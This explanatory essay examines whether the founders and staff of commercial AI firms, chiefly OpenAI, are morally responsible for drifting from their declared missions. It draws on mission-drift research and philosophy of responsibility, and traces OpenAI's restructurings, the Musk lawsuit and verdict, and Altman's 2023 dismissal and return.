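# Moral responsibility of founders and staff of commercial AI firms for mission drift

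## What mission drift is and what it takes to be responsible for it

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move away from its declared purpose, usually towards profit. Management scholars first studied it in charities and social enterprises, which are businesses run to serve a social aim. Critics now apply the term to the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Several of these companies began by publicly promising to put safety or the common good before profit. They have since taken billions from investors, and critics say they no longer keep that promise.

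A company's drift from its mission does not by itself establish that anyone is to blame. A firm can end up far from its founding purpose without anyone having decided that it should, and its founders, managers and staff can each blame a competitor, a funder or a colleague. Judging them requires knowing what they promised, what they understood at the time and what else they could have done.

### The firms and their legal forms

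OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders and first backers included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose, and usually only they or the state's attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. When research came to cost more than donors would give, OpenAI set up for-profit subsidiaries under the nonprofit and sold stakes in them. Investors, including Microsoft, agreed to cap their returns at no more than one hundred times their investment, an arrangement known as capped-profit. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit controls and partly owns.

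A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This form permits directors to put the mission first but does little to make them do so. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, reports that many scholars doubt how much the form binds anyone. The people affected have no right to sue. Shareholders can sue, but courts defer heavily to directors on how to strike the balance.

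Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, and a trust elects most of its board. Its founders and employees hold shares alongside outside investors, including Google and Amazon, which have both invested very large sums.

Google DeepMind has the simplest structure. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with its own research group, Google Brain. It is wholly owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, a conventional listed company. Google DeepMind has no benefit-corporation charter of its own, so a charge of drift against it has to be based on what its founders and Google publicly pledged.

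### Drift, adaptation and insincere promises

Much of the research on drift concerns hybrid organisations, which combine for-profit and not-for-profit ways of organising. Wolf and Mair (2019), citing Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, describe drift in such organisations as losing sight of the social mission under market and political pressure. The usual example is microfinance, which lends small sums to poor people. A lender can drift just by making larger loans, because these go to richer clients.

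Researchers have suggested several causes of mission drift. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* (Cornforth, 2014) stresses heavy dependence on a single provider of resources. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, points out that financial goals are easier to measure than social ones and therefore easier to stick to. *Beyond shareholder value maximization* (Battilana et al., 2022) traces the worry about mission drift back to Max Weber and to the sociologist Philip Selznick, who warned in 1957 of a "cult of efficiency".

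There is less agreement on what exactly counts as drift. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define it as a gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they take it to stand for. On this view drift can be useful, since an organisation that never departs from its image may fail to adapt. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, in *Anchors Aweigh?* (2020), object that this blurs the difference between drift and deliberate strategic change. Earlier writers had used the term for a slow, unintended change that people often recognise only afterwards. The objection matters a good deal for blame, because a deliberate change of strategy has a date and somebody who made the decision, while a slow, unintended one may have neither. Defining drift by perception is also a problem because outsiders can be wrong, and nobody deserves blame merely for appearing to have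 abandoned a mission.

A small business makes these distinctions clearer. Suppose Ana opens a bakery and paints a promise on the window to give one loaf in ten to a homeless shelter. After a year, she replaces her wood oven with a gas one. This is adaptation, a change of means to a fixed end, and the shelter has no grounds for complaint. If she instead cuts the shelter's share a little every few months, until she is selling all of that bread to a café, she has drifted. If she made the promise only to attract customers and meant to drop the practice once she had them, she deceived people from the start rather than drifting.

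The line between means and ends is harder to draw for AI companies, whose leaders often say that only the means have changed. *Safeguarding Purpose Integrity in Social Enterprises* (2026), a case study of the banking group ProCredit, draws on the philosopher John Dewey to argue that means are never morally neutral, because how an organisation pursues an end is part of what that end is. Whether or not this is true in general, it applies wherever the promise itself covered the means. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". This is a loosely worded promise about method, so a turn to closed models bears on it even if the final goal has survived.

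Anthropic's charter raises the opposite difficulty. Its stated purpose, "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", combines building the technology with being careful with it. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues point out that when an organisation fuses its goals like this, observers lack a clear standard for judging drift. A larger model might count as a step away from the mission or towards it. More specific promises, such as a commitment to pause under stated conditions, give critics a firmer standard.

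As for insincerity, Mair, Mayer and Lutz (2015), in *Navigating Institutional Plurality*, a survey of 70 social enterprises, distinguish symbolic hybrids from genuine ones. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* asks whether OpenAI's founders were ever committed to safe development, and concludes that there may be no easy answer, since they seem to have had social and commercial aims at the same time. What they gave up is some evidence of sincerity. They capped investors' returns, told investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", and left a nonprofit board with the power to dismiss the chief executive. These concessions would be awkward for founders who saw the mission only as advertising, although they may also have helped to recruit idealistic researchers.

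### Amoral drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to shed their social commitments over time. Their model starts with a "clean" company and a bidder who wants to buy it, make it "dirty" and raise its profits. Each small shareholder may prefer a clean company, but knows that a single vote is unlikely to decide the sale, so feels little responsibility for the result and accepts the bidder's price. The directors expect this and make the company dirty themselves, so that no bidder can raise profits by doing so. Many directors also mistakenly believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so the drift can happen without a bidder. Hart and Zingales's remedies all move power away from ordinary shareholders.

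OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly that, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guarded against the wrong threat. It says the threat came from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company needs in order to operate. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. Microsoft supplied both money and computing power. OpenAI's nonprofit board formally answered to no shareholder, but it could not run the company without these employees and Microsoft. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave en masse, Microsoft assured them of jobs, and Altman was back within days.

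It is unclear how much this proves. The chapter presents its reading of those days as speculation, and staff may have had reasons besides their equity for wanting Altman back. Its claim about Anthropic is a prediction, based on less history. Still, the chapter identifies a pressure that the firms' designs did little to contain.

The founders created this pressure by paying people in equity, which is why superstakeholders exist. The chapter calls this a necessity, since a young company has little else to offer, but it also describes alternatives. A firm could grant shares whose number depends on safety results, or issue debt that converts into equity if the founders abandon the mission. However, safety is hard to measure, some harms may surface decades after a three-year share award has paid out, and few investors want such debt. So the founders had other options, though poor ones, and how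 much blame they bear depends partly on how poor those options were.

### Control and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes the usual account of moral responsibility, in which a person is responsible for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it.

People can be under a lot of pressure and still have control over what they do. The philosopher Moritz Schlick held that people are unfree when someone locks them up or forces them to act at gunpoint. Commercial competition seldom works like that. Later philosophers loosened the condition further, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives an example from Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides, for reasons of his own, to do something. Unknown to him, Black stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never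 wavers, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible, because he acted on his own reasons. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built on such cases to argue that people have control when the process behind their decision would have registered good reasons to decide differently. An executive who wanted an outcome may therefore be responsible for it even if the market left no choice.

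The knowledge condition covers what one is doing, why it matters morally, what will probably follow and, some philosophers add, what else one could do. Ignorance can excuse a person unless it is their own fault. If Ana no longer knows how much bread the shelter gets because she has stopped opening the delivery book, her ignorance does little to excuse her. Holly Smith calls this kind of lapse a "benighting act".

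Philosophers dispute when people are to blame for their ignorance. Michael Zimmerman and others argue that they are to blame only if the ignorance traces back to a moment when they knowingly did wrong, and such moments may be rare. Critics reply that people could then escape blame by avoiding the thought that they might be doing wrong. The dispute applies to gradual drift because every step can look small to the person taking it, and it may be nobody's job to consider the steps together.

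### Explanation, excuse and justification

Now suppose a supermarket opens across the road from Ana's bakery. Her takings fall by a third, and she stops sending loaves to the shelter and sells them to the café instead.

The supermarket and the lost takings explain her conduct, and anyone who knew the figures might have predicted it. But they don't show whether she is to blame, because people also do inexcusable things for reasons we can understand.

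Ana might go further and say that without the café's money she would have closed by Christmas, and the shelter would then have had no more bread from her. This is a justification, a claim that an act that looked wrong was right in the circumstances. Whether it holds depends on whether she really would have closed, whether she could have halved the shelter's share or raised her prices instead, and whether she started the deliveries again once trade recovered.

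Someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies being fully to blame for it. Perhaps Ana's manager diverted the loaves and falsified the book, or Ana was seriously ill that month and could hardly think. The shelter was still wronged, but she is less to blame, or not to blame at all. Excuses come in degrees, and fear of losing the business might reduce her blame without removing it. Baron observes in *Excuses, Excuses* that philosophers have found it hard to agree on where the boundary between excuse and justification lies. Everyday speech blurs it, since "I had no choice" can mean that the act was right, or that it was wrong but nobody could fairly have expected better.

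Even a good plea about the moment of choice can fail because of an earlier choice. Suppose Ana had borrowed heavily the year before to open a second shop, knowing that the repayments would leave nothing over for free bread. She would then have had no real choice by the time the supermarket came, but partly because of her own decision. Holding people responsible for a forced choice because an earlier free choice of theirs created it is known as tracing. Tracing requires some foresight, so the loan counts against Ana only if she saw, or should have seen, where it might lead.

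Suppose, finally, that one night the shelter runs out of food and turns people away. Ana's decision contributed to that, along with the supermarket's arrival and perhaps a cut in the council's grant. Contributing to an outcome does not by itself make her morally responsible for it. Carolina Sartorio's principle, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, provided they meet the conditions on knowledge. If Ana had good reason to believe that another bakery had taken over the deliveries, she might not be responsible for the shortage.

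Blame for the act is a separate matter. If she broke her word without warning when she could have kept it, she acted badly even if a donor filled the gap and nobody went hungry. The duty to put things right is also separate, and can fall on people who did nothing wrong. A buyer who takes over the bakery and keeps the sign on the window because customers like it should either send the bread or take down the sign. Executives and directors who joined an AI company after its drift began are in a similar position.

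### The pleas

Defenders of the AI companies' leaders and staff rely mostly on four arguments. The first is necessity, the claim that nobody could have pursued the mission without the commercial step. There is a precedent in microfinance. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues recount that criticism of lenders that had turned for-profit receded once the lenders argued that only public capital would let them reach enough poor people. The second is the problem of many hands, the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people each contribute a little. The third is replaceability, the claim that abstaining changes nothing, or makes matters worse, because someone less careful would take one's place. The fourth is normative realism about business, the view that business has its own rules, so ordinary moral standards only partly apply to it. Employees can use any of these arguments and add that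 they did not make the decisions. They then have to answer the charge of complicity, which is responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong whose main author is someone else.

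## OpenAI's founders and the turn to profit: was the money necessary?

OpenAI's leaders have defended both of the company's restructurings, in 2019 and 2025, as necessary. They say that building advanced AI turned out to cost billions of dollars, and that only investors, not donors, would provide that much. Outsiders can check this against what the founders wrote at the time, because a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, made many of their emails and private notes public.

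### The promise and its cost

In May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote in an email that "someone other than Google" should develop advanced AI first. He imagined a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world while its staff earned "startup-like compensation". Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) quote this email in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's second restructuring. In December 2015 OpenAI announced that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

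Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, first planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them to announce $1 billion, to "avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. Most of the $1 billion never came. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors gave more than $90 million.

The founders also changed their minds about how much computing power they needed. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk that progress came from powerful ideas and that large computing clusters "play a less important role". By June 2017 he thought otherwise, because researchers had learned to run a single experiment across hundreds of chips. The smallest cluster a lab needed to compete was now ten to a hundred times larger. In July he set out a plan for OpenAI to have the best AI results every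 year, go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". He believed less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. These emails appear in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024).

| Date | Sum | What it was |
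|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $100 million | Altman and Brockman's first fundraising plan |
| December 2015 | $1 billion | The funding commitment OpenAI announced |
| From 2015 | About $130 million | All donations to the nonprofit |
| July 2017 | $17–18 million | Upper estimate for the larger chip cluster over the next year |
| July 2017 | Under $10 billion | Sutskever's estimate of the hardware needed for AGI |
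| November 2017 | $150 million | Brockman's upper estimate of OpenAI's needs in 2018 |
| 2019–2024 | $13.75 billion | Microsoft's investments |

Brockman's upper estimate for 2018 was more than donors gave the nonprofit in all its years of fundraising, and $10 billion was over seventy times what they gave. On the founders' own figures, gifts at that rate could not have paid for the plan. But the founders needed investors for the lab they wanted in a few years' time, and OpenAI was not about to run out of money. In the notes where he gave the $150 million figure, Brockman added that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth", though he may have been counting money that its first investors had promised.

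### Two restructurings

In the summer of 2017 all four main founders, including Musk, favoured some kind of for-profit, but they fell out over who would run it. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. The others feared this could give him sole control of AGI. On 20 September Musk told them to leave or to continue as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding them until they committed to staying. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk later proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018.

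In March 2019 OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, with the nonprofit in control and entitled to everything above the cap. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard Musk's case, gave further details in a January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). The total cap was "north of $250 billion", and investors had to receive that much before the nonprofit got its share of the rest. OpenAI also moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The first deal gave Microsoft the exclusive right to sell one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make that model open source.

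OpenAI's next plan went further. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would no longer control it but would own shares and fund charitable work in health care, education and science. Hedley and colleagues asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their co-signatories included former OpenAI employees, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, the economists behind the theory of amoral drift.

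The restructuring that OpenAI completed on 28 October 2025 left the nonprofit in control and removed the cap on investors' profits. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's stake at about $130 billion and said it would receive more shares if the company reached a valuation milestone. Microsoft received 27 per cent, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the nonprofit's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion by the end of 2025, and it had made about $41 million in grants that year.

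### Brockman's notes

Musk's lawyers emphasized Brockman's personal files from 2017. In September, during the quarrel over control, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit with a public purpose. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, since "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He expected that Musk would correctly complain that "we weren't honest with him in the end". Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

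OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts that soften some of this. Musk was demanding that Brockman and Sutskever commit to the nonprofit on his terms. They thought it would be deceptive to agree and then set up a for-profit anyway, so they did not agree. On this reading, Brockman's line about a lie explains why they did not agree. The extracts also contain a ranked list of options: a b-corp with suitable controls, then a nonprofit "w/ lots of funding", then leaving to start something else. The nonprofit was therefore acceptable to them if somebody would fund it.

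Even in context, the notes leave some doubt about whether Brockman was honest with Musk. He and Altman had reassured Musk in September, and in January 2018 Brockman was still telling him that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit". Gonzalez Rogers ruled that the notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive", and left the question for trial.

There is also evidence of mixed motives outside the diary. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. At trial, Sutskever explained the origins of the for-profit differently, testifying that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer", and that working out how to get one was the "genesis of the for-profit conversations" (The Ringer, 2026). The two accounts can both be true, since people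 often want money for themselves and for their project at once.

Wanting to be rich does not by itself defeat the claim that the money was necessary. If the baker Ana would have closed without the café's money, she was right to sell it the shelter's bread, even if she also enjoyed the income. Her motive matters more to how far anyone should trust her accounts. Someone hoping for a billion dollars is badly placed to judge whether there is a cheaper way, and Brockman's stake had grown to roughly $30 billion by the time of the trial, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

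### The verdict of May 2026

Musk sued in federal court in August 2024 and eventually made 26 claims. Shortly before the trial he dropped his fraud allegations, as Fortune (2026) reported, leaving claims of unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust against OpenAI and its leaders. A breach of charitable trust is a violation of the legal duty to use a gift for the specific charitable purpose for which the donor gave it. Musk asked the court to award as much as $134 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm and to remove Altman and Brockman.

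On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and said that substantial evidence supported it. A related claim that Microsoft had aided the breach failed along with the main one.

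The time limits were two or three years, depending on the claim, so the jury had to decide whether Musk knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong by 2021 or 2022. He had already written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". After the verdict, he called its basis a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The Ringer said an appeal was unlikely to succeed because appeal courts seldom overturn a jury's finding of fact.

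Time limits on lawsuits exist because evidence gets lost, witnesses forget, and defendants should not face the threat of a lawsuit for ever. These reasons have no bearing on whether OpenAI's founders acted well in 2017 or 2019. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, accepted that the verdict did not resolve whether his clients had stayed true to the mission. Even a verdict on the merits would have answered a narrower question than the moral one, because OpenAI could have owed Musk nothing in law and still have broken a promise to the public. The court had to ask whether Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, which the judge had called a "toss-up" in March 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

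The finding has some indirect bearing on the founders' honesty. If Musk ought to have known by 2021 what OpenAI was doing, its leaders cannot have hidden the turn to profit very well. However, Musk was an unusually well-placed donor, and someone who knew the facts in 2021 may still have believed a false assurance in 2017. No jury heard the fraud claims, which would have tested those assurances.

### The necessity plea in four premises

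The plea needs all of the following to be true:

1. The end was valuable enough to justify departing from the promise.
2. No other route to that end existed.
3. The departure was no larger than the end required.
4. OpenAI told the people who had relied on the promise.

The last premise is needed because even someone who is right to break a promise owes a warning to the people counting on it. If the plea succeeds, the turn to profit was justified. If it fails, the founders might still be excused, for example if they honestly and reasonably believed they had no alternative.

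### What the money was for

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This is a different goal from building AGI first, as OpenAI's leaders have acknowledged. Brockman said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, says that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others to achieve it. A laboratory needs billions of dollars to lead the field, but might manage on millions if it only wants AGI to go well.

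The founders' argument, set out in OpenAI's Charter, was that OpenAI must be at "the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is reasonable, since researchers who cannot build the most advanced systems will struggle to study their dangers or persuade others to adopt safeguards. And in 2017 the likely winner of the race to AGI was Google, whose duties to shareholders were the founders' reason for starting OpenAI. OpenAI can also point to the hundreds of millions of people who use a free version of its technology.

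Hedley and colleagues reply that who gets there first matters only if the winner behaves differently from its competitors. They cite reports that OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a release date, broke a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, and coerced departing employees into signing agreements not to criticise it. In their view, the main thing that set OpenAI apart was its nonprofit duty to humanity, which it was then proposing to remove from the business.

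This reply exposes a tension in the plea, because the more OpenAI gives up in order to lead, the less reason outsiders have to want it to lead. The argument could survive a small concession to investors, but a large enough concession would remove the reason for making it. People also dispute whether having a careful company at the front helps at all. That dispute is about replaceability, and Anthropic's founders have more at stake in it.

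### Other routes

Altman defended the turn to profit in 2023 by saying, "We had tried and failed enough to raise the money as a nonprofit," and that he saw no path forward there. The founders did try, after agreeing with Musk in November 2017 to raise money for the nonprofit. Musk warned them that people named on OpenAI's website had given nothing, and that donors would "run to the hills" if they heard the figure $10 billion. By the end of January 2018, Brockman was reporting some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". In March, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman described a new commercial venture to Microsoft.

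The founders seem to have spent only about four months on large-scale fundraising for the nonprofit before approaching Microsoft with commercial plans. A longer campaign might have raised more, but probably not seventy times more. Critics have not identified anyone who would have given OpenAI billions.

Public money is harder to assess. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a path for OpenAI from nonprofit to for-profit to government project, and marked the last stage "when: ??". He thought of government as the last stage, not as a source of funds before then. Nobody can say what a government would have paid in 2018 for a laboratory best known for an AI that beat people at a video game. The government would probably also have wanted control of the laboratory.

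The partnerships on offer had drawbacks. Tesla would have given OpenAI an immediate billion-dollar budget, but Sutskever and Brockman had already objected that Tesla owed its shareholders the highest return it could get. On that point, the capped-profit company was closer to the original promise than Musk's alternative. Microsoft had supplied the nonprofit with discounted computing since 2016 in exchange for being named as a sponsor, but this fell far short of providing a supercomputer.

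OpenAI could also have helped another laboratory. Its Charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. Hedley and colleagues suggest that OpenAI could offer its resources to another American company or to the US government. This was more realistic in 2025, when there were several leading companies, than in 2018, when the obvious candidate was the Google laboratory OpenAI had been founded to counter.

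The remaining options were to work more slowly or to stop. In its 2019 announcement OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to scale much faster than we'd planned", and its leaders could have decided otherwise. They could have kept publishing research and studying safety with a few hundred people, or closed OpenAI and let its staff return to the universities and companies they came from. Musk thought a laboratory that small would be irrelevant and would have no chance against Google without billions a year. He may have been right about the competition, but a laboratory can do useful work without beating Google.

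The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the premise. OpenAI probably needed investors to lead the field, but it has not established that it needed them to serve its mission, because that depends on the claim that its mission required it to lead.

### How much OpenAI gave up

Altman described the 2019 structure as an attempt to get "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". The terms were unusual for a startup. The nonprofit's board kept control, and only a minority of its members could hold stakes in the company. Investors and employees signed agreements that the Charter came first, even at the expense of their stakes. A draft reply to Musk from October 2022 mentions that the board could "cancel all equity if needed for safety".

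Other terms are harder to defend as the minimum necessary. The nonprofit would get no share of the surplus until investors had received more than $250 billion. To show that the cap had to be so high, OpenAI would need evidence that investors had turned down a lower one. Moving all the employees to the company raises a similar doubt, since a nonprofit that controls a company on paper but employs nobody has few resources of its own to rely on if the two disagree. The failed dismissal of Altman in November 2023 exposed this weakness.

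The 2025 restructuring offers a better test, because OpenAI first proposed one version and then carried out another. OpenAI argued that its structure made it hard to attract investment, and SoftBank, a Japanese investor, did make $22.5 billion of funding conditional on a restructuring, as SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported. But Hedley and colleagues pointed out that investors were objecting to the complicated profit caps, and that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying those meant ending the nonprofit's control. OpenAI eventually kept the nonprofit in control and SoftBank still approved the money, so the original plan to end that control would have given up more than the investors required.

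OpenAI's leaders deserve some credit for settling on the smaller change, but it is less clear how much control the nonprofit has in practice. Local News Matters reported in May 2026 that the nonprofit's board and the company's board were identical except for one person, which makes it hard to imagine one overruling the other.

Whether removing the cap was a good trade for the nonprofit depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received little if the company was merely very successful, and almost everything if it became the most profitable business in history. Now it owns a large stake but shares any enormous profits with investors. This looks like a good deal for the charity to someone who doubts that AGI is coming, but OpenAI's leaders did not share that doubt. In 2019 they wrote that if they succeeded, they expected to create "orders of magnitude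 more value" than they would owe investors and staff. By that forecast, the nonprofit gave up most of what the cap was meant to protect.

### What donors and the public knew

OpenAI turned to profit openly. Altman sent Musk draft terms for the new company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, before OpenAI published it. Musk's only recorded response was to ask Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit.

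Altman's omissions are more troubling. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that he told Musk the specifics of the profit cap, or that nearly all the nonprofit's assets had moved. He did tell Musk that investors understood they "should never expect a profit", although they stood to receive up to a hundred times their money. That might have been a fair warning about risk, but it would have given a donor little idea of the sums involved. Even Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered in March 2018 whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that others could build a "closed, for profit thing on its back".

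The public later had reason to feel misled. In May 2023 Altman told the US Congress that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on [its] long-term mission", and the first safeguard he listed was control by the nonprofit. Hedley and colleagues ask what had changed by September 2024 to turn such safeguards into obstacles. According to the January 2026 order, Altman had shared restructuring plans with Microsoft in February 2022, fifteen months before he testified, and one objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control". His testimony accurately described OpenAI as it then was, and plans are not always carried out. But legislators deciding how far to rely on a safeguard would have wanted to know that the company had considered dropping it.

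Giving notice of the change would not have settled the matter. A donor who learns of it can stop giving, as Musk eventually did, but cannot undo earlier gifts. The public had no gifts to withhold and could only rely on the attorneys general to object on its behalf.

### Tracing the need for billions

Suppose that at each restructuring OpenAI had to take the money or fall behind. By tracing, its leaders might still be responsible for having got into that position, as Ana was when her loan left her unable to spare any bread. Tracing requires an earlier choice that they made freely and whose consequences they foresaw or should have foreseen.

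When OpenAI's founders promised freedom from financial pressure in 2015, they probably did not know that they could not keep the promise. Altman said in 2022 that they had not foreseen how much scale would matter, and Sutskever's email of February 2016 supports him. Musk had suggested in November 2015 that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would "probably" be better, but he was worried about staff incentives, not the price of computers. The founders may have been naive to make the promise before they knew what their research would cost, but that is a much milder fault than making it in bad faith.

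By July 2017 the founders could see that they would need a lot of money. Sutskever planned for OpenAI to have the best results every year, and he warned that the chips, staff and hardware advantage this called for would "ultimately require large amounts of capital". He also observed that funding was the biggest part of the plan outside their direct control. When the founders later said that the mission required billions, they were partly describing the consequences of a strategy they had freely chosen.

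Tracing shows that the founders were responsible for the predicament, but not that they were to blame for it. A surgeon who takes on a risky operation is responsible for the hard choices that come up during it, but she did nothing wrong if the patient needed the operation. Likewise, if OpenAI had to lead to make AGI safer, choosing to lead was right even though it made outside investment unavoidable. Tracing therefore does not refute Altman's defence, but it does mean that he cannot rely on the market alone and must also defend the decision to compete for the lead.

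Tracing counts for more against the second restructuring. In 2019 OpenAI's leaders wrote safeguards because they knew that investors' interests might conflict with the mission. They declared themselves committed to the mission, "legally and personally", "regardless of how the world evolves". In later funding rounds they accepted terms that worked against those safeguards. Hedley and colleagues quote a court filing in which OpenAI said investors had insisted on being released from certain commitments, or on getting their money back with interest, if it failed to simplify its capital structure. By 2025 the company did stand to lose billions unless it restructured, but its leaders had signed those terms years after they learned what AI cost, and they had promised to resist this kind of pressure.

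OpenAI still needs capital. In June 2026 it announced that it had filed confidentially for a possible stock market listing, while it was worth $852 billion and losing money. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, quotes an analyst, Nate Elliott, who saw few other sources of the "enormous capital required to support its costs".

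## OpenAI's staff and the return of Sam Altman in November 2023: responsibility among many hands

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, and within five days it agreed to reinstate him. Microsoft helped force the reversal, but so did OpenAI's own employees, nearly all of whom threatened to leave. Many of them had joined because of the mission that the board existed to protect.

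### The five days

Directors Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley voted to remove Altman. Sutskever had sent the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner later testified that there was "no one single cause", only a pattern concerning Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

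GeekWire used more than 200 court documents to reconstruct what followed. At noon on Friday the board told Altman he was fired, and published a statement saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". It also removed Greg Brockman as a director, and he resigned from the company hours later. Murati became interim chief executive. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before Altman did.

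By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could take in Altman's team. The company estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that it was prepared to hire Altman and key colleagues. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Nadella acknowledged at trial an offer of up to $29 billion but denied demanding Altman's reinstatement.

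The staff letter appeared on Monday. About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the total at 747 of 770 employees by the end of the day. The Associated Press obtained a copy but could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The signatories wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees" (quoted in the South China Morning Post). They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote.

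On Tuesday Altman discussed possible new directors with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but Nadella rejected one candidate by text message and Scott gave another a "strong strong no". That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a board of D'Angelo, the economist Larry Summers and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter. The other three directors who had voted to dismiss Altman left the board.

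### What the signatories wanted and what they knew

Many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were selling shares to Thrive Capital, and possibly other investors, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The buyers had not yet paid, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Employees also risked little by threatening to leave, since Microsoft was offering them jobs and the head of the software company Salesforce had promised to match anyone's pay. These incentives help explain why the letter spread so fast, but they don't establish why any particular person signed.

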